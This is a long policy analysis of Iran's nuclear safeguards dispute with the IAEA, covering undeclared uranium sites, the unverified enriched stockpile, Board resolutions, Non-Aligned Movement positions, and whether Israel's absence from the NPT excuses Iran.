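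**Marivan** is the Agency's name for an explosives test site near Abadeh, in southern Iran. Iran also delayed the Agency's visit to this site until August 2020, and Albright and colleagues say it razed the site's support area after the Agency began asking about it. Inspectors found particles of depleted uranium but could not enter a control bunker, which Iran later demolished. The Agency believes Iran carried out four explosive tests there in 2003 with full-scale hemispherical systems for compressing a bomb's core. It also believes Iran planned a test containing uranium, but does not know whether that test took place. Iran says the site was a disused mine where it disposed of old munitions, that scrap collectors pulled down the building, and that the photographs behind the accusation cannot be trusted. In 2023, Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium. The Agency then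 stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but did not change its view of the explosive tests.

Iran's accounts also have a gap. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran made uranium metal without declaring it. Iran later declared the leftovers and sent them to a conversion plant to be dissolved. In March 2022 inspectors measured 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium there, which did not match Iran's declaration. Iran corrected the plant's accounts in 2024, but the correction meant the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had declared two decades earlier. Some uranium from the experiments was therefore missing, and the Agency said measurement error could not explain it. Iran called the calculation incorrect and pointed out that the laboratory's material had been under Agency seal since 2003, but the seal cannot show what happened to the uranium before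 then.

Iran's main objection to this evidence is that it comes from Israel, an enemy that has killed Iranian scientists and has stayed outside the NPT. The objection carries some weight for the explosive tests and the neutron sources, where the Agency's conclusions depend more on documents and photographs. It carries much less for the uranium particles. Israel may have told inspectors where to look, but the inspectors took the samples themselves. Sabotage could in principle explain the particles, but a saboteur would have had to plant several different kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and contaminate Varamin as well, and Iran has not published evidence that anyone did.

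Iran also objects that these events are more than twenty years old, and most of them are. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the Agency's May 2025 assessment, which described "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. According to Iran, the same assessment reported no credible sign that such a programme was still running. But the Agency also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the old programme at Turquzabad until 2018. By then the JCPOA was in force and Iran was telling inspectors that it had declared everything. UN News (2025) reported Grossi's complaint that Iran had given no technically credible explanation despite years of consultations.

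### The unverified stockpile

The more urgent concern is uranium that Iran did declare. The Agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the Agency estimated the rest from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past operations. The Agency has not been able to check any of this uranium since.

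This stockpile is often said to be enough for ten weapons. That estimate uses the Agency's planning figure, which treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, the stockpile contains up to 440.9 × 0.6, or about 265, kilograms of uranium-235, which is enough for ten bombs. Iran would probably first enrich the material to about 90%, since a bomb made from 60% uranium would be large and unwieldy. Most enrichment work happens in the early stages, so this last step needs comparatively little time and few centrifuges.

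The Agency calls the lack of access a "proliferation concern" because it could not tell if Iran had moved the uranium into a weapons programme. It does not allege that Iran has done so. The Agency aims to check material of this kind about once a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon quickly, but by December 2026 nearly eighteen months had passed since its last check. It has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, camera footage and measurements that lets inspectors say that today's material is the same as last month's.

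Much of the stockpile probably survived the bombing. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the Agency has confirmed Iran stored uranium enriched to 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which appears to have escaped destruction in June 2025. In February 2026 the Agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and asked to inspect the complex. Iran replied the same day, saying the complex had been illegally attacked. Satellite images cannot show what the vehicles carried, so they cannot settle whether the traffic was innocent.

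The Agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because inspectors lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make them. It has never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. A state with uranium at 60%, an unknown number of centrifuges and a plant in an unknown place could finish the enrichment in secret. The Agency has not claimed to know whether Iran intends to do so.

Iran correctly points out that the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. But the EU sees "no credible civilian justification" for so much highly enriched uranium, and Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna also said in June 2025 that there was no cause for concern as long as a country's nuclear activities were under Agency monitoring. The monitoring stopped ten days later. By Iran's own test, there is now cause for concern,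 whoever is to blame for the interruption.

### What "no diversion" means

Iran answers nearly all of this by saying that the Agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram". That is true, but auditing the material Iran has declared cannot show that Iran has declared everything.

The Agency concluded that declared nuclear material in 31 states, including Iran, remained in peaceful use in 2024. Iran's mission quoted the Agency's sentence in full, and it does support Iran's claim for declared material. It does not cover the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad, which Iran never declared. The Agency thinks that uranium may have been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards, and it cannot tell which without Iran's help.

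Since then Iran has lost even the narrower assurance. In January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. The Board's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), noted that the Agency's annual report for 2025 drew no conclusion about the declared material it had been unable to verify. Inspectors who cannot see the uranium could not report a diversion if one happened, so Najafi's statement in September that nobody had reported one does not show that none occurred.

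### The finding and the duty to report it

The Board did not accuse Iran of diversion in June 2025 either. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its resolution of 12 June, it found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. It found separately, under Article 19, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It also said that Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

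The resolution is weak where it relies on Lavisan-Shian. The Board listed it among three places where Iran had failed to declare material or activities, although the Agency had decided in 2022 that the issue was "no longer outstanding". Iran could reasonably question whether it can rely on such a decision. The Board's actual demands were narrower. It wanted credible explanations for the particles at two sites, the present location of the material or equipment, and the documents and access needed to check Iran's answers. It also said it would no longer need to deal with the matter if Iran provided these and the Agency verified them.

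The Board did not send its finding to the Security Council that June. The Quad introduced the resolution that finally did so in September 2026, arguing that the Statute had required a report all along. In its speech, published by the UK Government, the Quad listed the times the Board had held back, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. It said Iran had responded to this patience by admitting no inspectors at all in the latest quarter. It described the new resolution as serving "one narrow purpose", to carry out an overdue duty.

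The text also renewed the Board's demands on Iran, required Grossi to keep reporting every quarter, and called for talks without preconditions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The political choice to postpone the report had worked in Iran's favour, though, because a Board that strictly followed the Quad's reading of the Statute would have reported Iran in June 2025.

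### Grossi's position

Grossi has pressed for access as hard as the Quad has, but he has kept some distance from its resolutions. *IAEA passes resolution demanding access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites* reports that he told the Board before the vote in November 2025, "We are not asking anybody to draft a resolution," and urged governments to concentrate on obligations under the NPT and the safeguards agreement. He also told the Board that week that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities and that he was in regular contact with Tehran (IAEA, 2025). A resolution put that contact at risk, and Iran formally ended the Cairo understanding on the day the Board voted.

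Despite the remark, he bears some responsibility for what the Board did. Its resolutions draw on his reports, often word for word, and his May 2025 assessment gave the Quad the basis for a finding of non-compliance. But the Board had requested that assessment, and a Director General who softened his findings to avoid a vote would have been making a political decision himself.

Grossi has gone further in addressing the attacks than Iran's complaints suggest. His June 2026 report identified Israel and the United States as the attackers and recalled General Conference resolutions under which any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter. He did not expressly condemn either government. He told the Board that month that only a lasting, verifiable diplomatic agreement could resolve the dispute, and he offered the Agency's inspectors to monitor one. He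 added that agreements without such verification "do not stand up to scrutiny" (IAEA, 2026).

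## What non-aligned states want from nuclear inspections

Many developing countries agree with parts of Iran's argument but also want inspectors to finish their work in Iran. The Non-Aligned Movement set out this position most fully at its Havana summit in September 2006, seven months after the Board first voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, which then chaired the Movement, sent the summit's statement to the Council in December, as the Council prepared its first sanctions on Iran (Malmierca Díaz, *Letter dated 21 December 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*, 2006).

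The leaders at Havana welcomed Iran's cooperation and noted the Agency's assessment that it had accounted for all the material Iran had declared. They also noted that the Agency was still checking for undeclared material, and encouraged Iran to "urgently continue to cooperate actively and fully". The Movement accepted the distinction between declared and undeclared material, which Iran blurs when it says inspectors never found "even one gram" diverted. Most news reports left out this distinction. RFE/RL's *Iran Wins Backing From Nonaligned Bloc* (2006), for example, described solid support for Iran and quoted Cuba's foreign minister rejecting "any monopoly over nuclear technology".

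### The Movement's fixed points

The Movement's 2012 and 2024 summit documents repeat five points from the Havana statement, and its 2025 and 2026 statements repeat several of them. Each point helps Iran to a limited extent.

**Peaceful technology.** The Non-Aligned Movement holds that every state has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and that others must respect how it chooses to make its fuel. Its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), delivered at the NPT review conference that April, claims a "sovereign right to develop full national nuclear fuel cycle" on behalf of the members that belong to the treaty. That cycle includes enrichment. This supports the part of Iran's sovereignty claim that relies on Article IV. But at Havana the leaders tied the right to each state's legal obligations, so the Movement defends enrichment that is subject to inspection.

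Developing states such as Brazil and India pressed for this right in the disarmament talks of the 1960s, according to The Loop's *The Global South in a changing nuclear order*, so the Movement did not invent it for Iran's benefit. Futter and Samuel, two scholars at the University of Leicester, argue that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons would have been impossible without this right, because many developing countries that favoured disarmament would not accept a ban on peaceful uses.

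**Legal duties and voluntary steps.** The Non-Aligned Movement's *Final Document* (2024), from its Kampala summit, asks for a "clear distinction" between what a state's safeguards agreement requires and what the state does voluntarily, so that voluntary steps do not become obligations. Iran's sovereignty claim depends on the same distinction, which fits the Additional Protocol well because states choose whether to join it. The distinction also makes practical sense, since a government has less reason to offer a concession it cannot take back. But Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement is legally binding. *Verification* (2025), a working paper by the Movement's NPT members, reaffirms that all non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty undertake to accept safeguards.

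The Non-Aligned Movement calls the Agency the "sole competent authority" for checking safeguards obligations and objects when governments pressure it. At Havana, the Movement wanted the Agency to resolve the Iranian case, which implied keeping the case out of the Security Council. At its Tehran summit, it regretted "unsubstantiated allegations of non-compliance" with treaties on weapons of mass destruction and asked accusers to supply evidence (Non-Aligned Movement, 2012). These positions help Iran argue that the governments that sponsor Board resolutions treat it selectively.

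The Non-Aligned Movement's position doesn't support Iran's attacks on the IAEA itself. In April 2026 the Movement's NPT members expressed "full confidence in the impartiality and professionalism of the IAEA". Iran belongs to that group, so it went along with a statement that its own officials contradict. The IAEA has also concluded that it cannot verify Iran's stockpile, and anyone who accepts the agency as sole judge should take that conclusion seriously.

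**Universal membership.** The same statement called on all four states outside the NPT to join without conditions, and separately demanded that Israel give up any nuclear weapons and accept full inspections. This supports the moderate version of Iran's claim about non-parties, which is that the Agency and its leading members should press Israel too.

The Movement has also rejected making inspections wait for political change. Israel argues that safeguards in the Middle East cannot be separated from the regional peace process. In the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2024), Uganda replied for the Movement that there was no "automatic sequence" between a peace settlement and inspections, and that inspections would help bring peace. If that reasoning is sound, it also applies to Iran's demand that the Agency condemn the attacks before inspections go ahead.

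**No attacks on nuclear facilities.** By 2006, the Non-Aligned Movement was already calling any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility a grave violation of international law. Its *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), made at the UN in October, condemned Israel and the United States by name for the June 2025 strikes on Iranian sites under safeguards. This is the point on which the Movement supports Iran most directly. But the remedy it proposes is a treaty banning such attacks. It did not suggest that a state whose sites have been bombed may keep inspectors out, and it condemned the strikes partly because they threatened the safeguards system.

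Iran's September 2026 statement that nuclear safety is each state's exclusive responsibility also has a source in the Movement's texts. The 2024 summit said something similar, but added that states must respond to accidents openly and share information about them quickly. The summit was discussing accidents and security, and did not extend the principle to inspections.

### Fairness and "nuclear apartheid"

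The Movement's main complaint about double standards concerns the five recognised nuclear powers. Its NPT members said in April 2026 that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament". On this view, other states accepted inspections in return for disarmament, which the five have not delivered. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, argued in a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) that feelings of injustice influence how the Movement and the nuclear powers deal with each other, because governments don't act only out of self-interest. If he is right, some of the resentment Iran appeals to is sincere, and Western governments would be wrong to treat it all as a bargaining tactic.

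Some critics call this order "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used the phrase in a 1998 *Foreign Affairs* essay defending India's nuclear tests, seven years before Ahmadinejad used it at the UN. Political scientist Shampa Biswas wrote in 2001 that the phrase pointed to a real global hierarchy, but that India's Hindu nationalist government also used it to draw attention away from exclusion within India.

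The phrase "nuclear apartheid" describes the NPT's two classes of member fairly well, but people who use it want very different things. Singh was defending India's right to have the bomb, and Ahmadinejad was defending Iran's right to enrich uranium. Most of the Non-Aligned Movement wants to reduce the inequality by having the five recognized nuclear powers disarm and, until then, reveal more about their arsenals. At the Movement's 2024 summit, its NPT members asked the five to report the number, type and status of their warheads, their delivery vehicles and their stocks of material made for weapons. Iran has instead responded to the inequality by accepting less scrutiny of itself.

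### Different interests behind one text

*Diplomacy and Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, observes that the Movement has opposed stronger non-proliferation measures as unfair or too burdensome, but that its members' views and interests differ. William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, specialists in non-proliferation, argue in *Nuclear Politics and the Non-aligned Movement* (2012) that a small group of members has tended to dominate its politics. They draw on their experience in NPT and Agency negotiations, where they served on the delegations of states with observer status in the Movement. In a 2012 review of the book for Asia Times, Afrasiabi objected that they failed to see how Western powers manipulate the Agency, but this objection does not rebut their account of the Movement.

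South Africa and Indonesia want above all to protect access to nuclear technology. South Africa's Presidency has listed this "inalienable right" among the causes the Non-Aligned Movement should support, along with an end to unilateral sanctions on Iran. Both countries defend a state's freedom to refuse an Additional Protocol, but each has had one in force for more than twenty years. At the IAEA's 2024 General Conference, South Africa asked Israel to sign one.

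Egypt's main concern is Israel, and each year it submits a resolution on Middle East safeguards to the IAEA General Conference. In the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2016), which covers the 2015 session, Egypt's delegate asked governments to deal with proliferation in the region "without applying double standards". He said that a vote for the resolution would convince NPT members that they had been right to join. Iran makes much the same point about incentives, but Egypt has acted on it more cautiously. In protest at Israel's position, Egypt has long declined to sign an Additional Protocol while Israel's facilities remain uninspected, but it still accepts the comprehensive safeguards it agreed to.

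India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and are outside the NPT, so they cannot comfortably demand that Israel join. The Movement's wording has changed in a way that suits them. In 2006 and 2012 the leaders of all its members demanded that Israel accede to the treaty, but by 2024 only the leaders of "NAM State Parties to NPT" did so. The whole summit still told Israel to renounce its nuclear weapons, which India and Pakistan have not done themselves. India also treats membership as compatible with acting independently. It had already voted against Iran at the Board before the Havana summit. There its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, quoted Jawaharlal Nehru's description of non-alignment as "freedom of action", according to the Indian Embassy's *Statement by the Prime Minister at the XIV NAM summit* (2006).

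The Gulf Arab states belong to the Movement too, and they fear Iran. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5d* (2026) condemned Iran's attacks on several countries in the region during the second war. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike on 17 May 2026 damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup power. Whoever launched it, the strike gave the Gulf states their own reason to support a ban on such attacks. The Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, so the right to a full fuel cycle matters less to them than to Iran.

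Brazil is only an observer in the Movement, but it has similar concerns about its rights. It enriches uranium, has never signed an Additional Protocol and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Safeguards agreements allow a state to withdraw material from normal inspections for such a use, by arrangement with the Agency. UNODA's list of papers submitted to the 2026 review conference includes one from Brazil on its submarine programme and safeguards. Brazil has good reason to resist any precedent that makes optional access mandatory.

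Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement work closely with Western governments. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates joined Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and others in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). Chile and Peru, which is also a member, co-sponsored the September 2026 resolution against Iran, according to the UK Government.

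### Iran's part in the drafting

Iran has lobbied the Non-Aligned Movement since early in the dispute. On 27 January 2006, about a week before the Board voted to report Iran, the foreign ministers of Malaysia, South Africa and Cuba met Iran's foreign minister, who had asked to brief them, according to a joint statement by Iran and the Movement (2006).

Iran gained more influence when it chaired the Movement from August 2012 to September 2016. The Movement has no permanent secretariat, so the chair manages its affairs, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. At the summit that opened Iran's term, leaders said in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Tehran Declaration* (2012) that others must respect states' choices about nuclear fuel, "including those of the Islamic Republic of Iran". The summit's much longer final document makes the same point without mentioning Iran. RFE/RL noted that a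 day earlier the Agency had accused Iran of blocking an investigation at Parchin, a military site near Tehran.

But the chairmanship seems to have changed the Movement's standard texts very little. At the General Conference in September 2015, Najafi, who was also Iran's ambassador in Vienna, read out the Movement's statement on the Middle East. In it the Movement regretted Israel's position and asked all states to work for universal safeguards. Another Iranian diplomat then spoke for Iran alone, accusing Israel of pursuing an illegal nuclear programme under the protection of permanent members of the Security Council. Iran evidently could not or chose not to put that language into the Movement's statement. Nine years later Uganda repeated much of Najafi's text almost word for word. Iran was also not the only influential drafter, since Indonesia chaired the Movement's working group on disarmament.

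Iran had more success after the June 2025 war. Mehr News Agency's *NAM members reject 'snapback' of sanctions against Iran* (2025) reports that, after a ministers' meeting in Kampala that October, Foreign Minister Araghchi said Iran had proposed several key additions to the final statement, including condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks. He had also urged the ministers to oppose the return of UN sanctions and met nine of his counterparts separately, according to the Iranian Foreign Ministry's *Iranian Foreign Minister Participates in 19th NAM Mid-Term Ministerial Meeting in Kampala* (2025). But in the Non-Aligned Movement's shorter *Kampala Declaration* (2025), the paragraph condemning the attacks names only Israel and does not mention nuclear sites.

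Araghchi announced that the Movement's members had firmly rejected snapback. At the UN a week earlier, the Movement had been more careful. It asked states to respect the "provisions and timelines" of Resolution 2231 and wanted the resolution to end on schedule. That wording favours Iran's view that the resolution expired in October 2025, but the Movement did not call snapback invalid, and snapback was one of the resolution's provisions. The Movement's NPT members repeated the wording in April 2026, six months after the expiry date.

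The Movement can adopt a text as long as no government objects strongly enough to block it. Few would block a non-binding final statement over one paragraph when, by Araghchi's count, it had more than 1,500. Iran's additions in 2025 therefore show that other members were willing to accept them, which is much less than active support. The points that the Movement has repeated under Cuban, Iranian and Ugandan chairs are better evidence of what its members want, especially where those points limit Iran as well as help it. Iran's influence also had limits in April 2026, two months after the second war began, when the Movement's NPT members told the review conference that they opposed attacks on nuclear facilities in general but did not mention Iran.

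## Does Israel's absence from the treaty excuse Iran?

The Non-Aligned Movement wants inspectors in Israel, but it has not said that Iran may refuse them until Israel accepts them. Iran's claim that Israel's absence from the treaty excuses its own conduct therefore needs other support, which could come from law, fairness or prudence. Each needs a separate test, because a state can have a legal duty that others enforce unfairly, and a state with a fair complaint can still pursue it in a way that leaves everyone worse off, including itself.

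### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't joined it without that state's consent. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, but the International Court of Justice has treated much of it, including its rules on breach, as customary law, which binds states whether or not they ratify the convention. Israel never joined the NPT, so it breaks no NPT duty by having nuclear weapons or by keeping inspectors out of Dimona. Grossi's answer to Baqaei was correct on this point.

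Israel faces one demand that has nothing to do with the NPT. After it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the Security Council passed Resolution 487, which called on Israel urgently to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Arab states argued in a 2019 paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), that Israel must therefore do so without preconditions. But the Council used the same mild verb when it called on Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, so Iran can't easily argue that the wording binds Israel but not Iran. Western governments that cite the Council's resolutions on Iran but seldom mention Resolution 487 are open to the same charge of inconsistency.

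Article 60 of the Vienna Convention covers what states may do about a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one member of a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A member that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other member can also suspend its own performance if the treaty is one where a breach by one state radically changes the position of all the rest. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, so Iran would want to use this last rule.

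Iran cannot use the rule against Israel, which never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it. Iran would have to accuse a member, most plausibly the United States. Article I of the NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make nuclear weapons, and Israel counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date. According to the IAEA's record, the Non-Aligned Movement complained at the 2024 General Conference that one nuclear-weapon state was giving Israeli scientists access to its nuclear facilities. Iran would have a serious case if it could prove that such access had helped Israel build weapons, but the Movement offered no proof of this. France did help Israel build the Dimona reactor, but that was before the NPT existed.

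Even if Iran proved that the United States had breached the treaty, it would still have to accept inspections, because its 1974 safeguards agreement requires them. That agreement is with the Agency, not with Israel or the United States. To suspend it for breach, Iran would have to show that the Agency had broken it, for example by leaking confidential information.

Iran's remaining option is to withdraw from the NPT under Article X, which requires a state to cite "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its supreme interests. Israel's arsenal alone would be a weak justification, because Israel was already outside the treaty and suspected of having the bomb when Iran ratified in 1970. The bombing of Iranian sites in 2025 and 2026 would be a stronger one. If Iran withdrew, its 1974 safeguards agreement would also end.

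If Iran left the treaty, it would lose Article IV, the basis of its claim to a treaty right to enrich uranium. It could also lose foreign supplies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of nearly fifty exporting states, normally requires comprehensive safeguards before its members sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Russia, which fuels Bushehr, is a member. Iran would still be answerable for past breaches, since the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 (2009) that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Iran would also have to give three months' notice, which would warn two governments that have already bombed it.

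Israel's absence does not entitle Iran to stay in the treaty and keep the inspectors out.

### The promise of 1995

Iran's complaint is much stronger as an argument about fairness. In 1995, 25 years after the NPT took effect, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or only for fixed periods, which gave Arab states some leverage. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, which hold the treaty's ratifications, sponsored the resolution on the Middle East that Baqaei cited. The resolution also called for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt's delegate told the 2024 General Conference that members had adopted the resolution in exchange for the indefinite extension. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, agrees that it was part of the package that persuaded the Arab states to accept the extension. Rauf once headed the Agency's office for verification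 and security policy, and is a sharp critic of the nuclear powers.

The exchange was lopsided because the Arab states permanently gave up their leverage in return for a promise from the sponsors that had no deadline. Every Arab state has since joined the treaty. Iran also has its own claim, since it first proposed a nuclear-free Middle East in 1974, under the Shah, with Egypt's support. Put this way, the grievance is that NPT members failed to keep a promise they made to each other, and the fact that Israel is outside the treaty doesn't answer it.

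At the 2010 Review Conference, members agreed that the three sponsors and the UN Secretary-General would convene a conference on the zone in 2012. Israel called the plan "deeply flawed" the next day and said it would take no part in carrying it out, according to a paper Iran submitted in 2019. Finland offered to host, and on 6 November 2012 Iran announced that it would attend. On 23 November the United States said the conference could not take place. It blamed conditions in the region and a lack of agreement among the states there, and said it would not support a meeting at which any of them faced "pressure or isolation". Russia said the same day that preparations were well advanced and asked for a new date no later than April 2013.

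Israel gave a different account of what happened next in a 2015 submission. It said that it had sent senior officials to all five rounds of talks held in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014, and that the Arab side had then broken them off. These were Israel's first direct talks with its neighbours on the subject in more than twenty years, so it was not simply refusing to engage. But the talks were meant to settle the agenda and terms of a conference, and inspections at Dimona were still a long way off.

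The 2015 Review Conference then failed because the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected its text on the Middle East conference. This is probably the most useful fact in the record for Iran's argument, because the United States and the United Kingdom had sponsored the 1995 resolution and were now blocking a step towards what they had promised.

In 2018 the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to convene a conference every year until the states of the region had agreed a treaty on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, with all decisions by consensus. Twenty-three states of the region took part in the first session in November 2019, but Israel did not attend that session or the next five. UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* records that in November 2025 the United States was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states absent. Egypt's delegate said in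 2024 that the Israeli and American seats had been left empty to show that the invitation still stood. Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026) reported a seventh session under way in November 2026.

The sessions have made slow progress. In 2025 participants were still exchanging views on what a treaty should contain, such as guarantees from the nuclear powers and ways to settle disputes. Some passages in the sessions' reports closely resemble Iran's complaints. At the fourth session, in 2023, an unnamed participant raised the "discriminatory approach" of the safeguards system and its handling of confidential data, and participants disagreed about whether to require the Additional Protocol.

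But the same report treats comprehensive safeguards as a minimum. It calls joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and fully complying with it, a "necessary prerequisite" for joining the zone. Even if the sponsors kept their 1995 promise, Iran would still have to admit the inspectors it now turns away.

### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

NPT members could have renewed the promise when they met again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, but they adopted nothing of substance. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that they did agree to hold the next review in 2031, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it. The 1995 resolution is unchanged, and there is no new plan for carrying it out.

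Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Clock Ticks Down* that the first draft by the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave the resolution its own section. Rauf writes that earlier versions reaffirmed the resolution, told states in the region outside the treaty to join without delay, and endorsed the yearly zone conference, but that little of this remained in the last version. He also says the text no longer reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 but only "recalled" them. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) describes the text as reaffirming them. The difference has no legal effect, because Viet never put the draft forward for adoption.

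He held it back largely because of one paragraph, which included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the conference president had cut an earlier passage condemning the attacks on Iranian facilities.

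Iran had accepted nearly the same words in the preamble to the JCPOA, so it is unlikely to have objected to the promise itself. Rauf says that Iran objected to being singled out. By then, the president had removed the paragraph on nuclear-armed North Korea and a reference to the Agency's safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant. Flatoff and Kimball attribute both cuts to apparent Russian objections. There was a reason to mention Iran, since the Board had found it in non-compliance a year earlier. But it was not even-handed to name Iran and leave out North Korea, apparently because North Korea had a nuclear power's support.

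The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the American delegate afterwards accused Iran of holding the treaty's members "hostage". Iran could make the same accusation against the United States, which would not drop the paragraph.

### Who owes Iran what

The sponsors of the 1995 resolution have treated Iran and the Arab states badly, but it is much less clear that this excuses Iran from inspections. The Agency did not make the resolution's promise, and the sponsors broke that promise to Egypt, Jordan and the Gulf states as much as to Iran. Those states still accept safeguards. They also depend on inspections in Iran for their own security, so Iran harms other victims of the broken promise when it refuses inspectors.

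The Agency has a duty concerning Israel that Grossi did not mention when he told reporters that Israel is not a party to the treaty. Every year the General Conference asks the Director General to consult Middle Eastern states about applying full safeguards to all nuclear activities in the region, including Israel's. In 2024 the Non-Aligned Movement regretted that he had made no further progress, and Sudan, speaking for the Arab states, said it was not enough to keep updating the technical reports. Grossi cannot make Israel agree, but the "institutional responsibility" Baqaei referred to is real, and Grossi could answer him better by showing what he has done to meet it.

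### Whether staying out pays

Israel's safeguards illustrate the practical worry that the system rewards states for never joining. The United States supplied the Soreq reactor on condition of inspections, and a 1975 agreement between the two countries and the Agency provides for them. American officials toured Dimona several times in the 1960s, but those visits ended in 1969. Rauf puts Israel's arsenal at 80 to 90 warheads. The Board has never found Israel in non-compliance over Dimona and could not, because no safeguards agreement covers the site. Iran has accepted far more inspection, so it has had far more chances to be caught in a breach.

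For a long time, countries that stayed outside the treaty had less access to nuclear trade. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. The group's rules later cut India off from most foreign reactors and fuel.

In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for comprehensive safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept the other eight reactors and its whole weapons complex closed to inspectors. The deal put more Indian reactors under inspection than before, as its supporters pointed out, but imported fuel for the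 civilian reactors also left more of India's own scarce uranium available for bombs, as critics had argued.

Six months before the waiver, the Security Council had imposed a third round of sanctions on Iran, which had no bomb and was enriching uranium under safeguards. But Iran had hidden nuclear work for years in breach of an agreement it had signed, and India had no comparable agreement to breach. A government deciding how much inspection to accept might still conclude that India was treated better because it had agreed to fewer obligations.

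The lesson is narrower than Iran makes it, though. India waited 34 years for its exemption and got it because the United States wanted a partner in Asia. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and didn't get it. Israel and India also built their weapons without first promising not to. North Korea is a closer precedent for a state that joins the treaty and then leaves, and it has the bomb but lives under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. The two outsiders that were treated generously had US support, which Iran would not have if it left.

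### Israel's reply

At the 2024 General Conference, Israel opposed a paragraph calling on all states in the region to join the NPT. Its delegate said that four of the region's treaty members, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, had broken their obligations, some by running secret weapons programmes. He argued that the treaty therefore did not solve the region's security problems. He added that several Arab states did not recognise Israel and that Iran openly called for its destruction. He said a nuclear-weapon-free zone would have to wait for a comprehensive peace, which he admitted seemed very distant, and for every state in the region to comply fully with its obligations.

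Egypt's delegate had already attacked this reasoning in 2009, asking how a peace could be comprehensive and lasting without a nuclear-free zone, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009). In 2024 Iraq's delegate called her country's past a flimsy pretext. The dates partly support them. Israel began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, before the NPT existed, so violations by the four cannot be the original reason for its arsenal. They are a more plausible reason for keeping it, because a state that has watched several neighbours cheat on a treaty has some grounds for doubting that the treaty would protect it.

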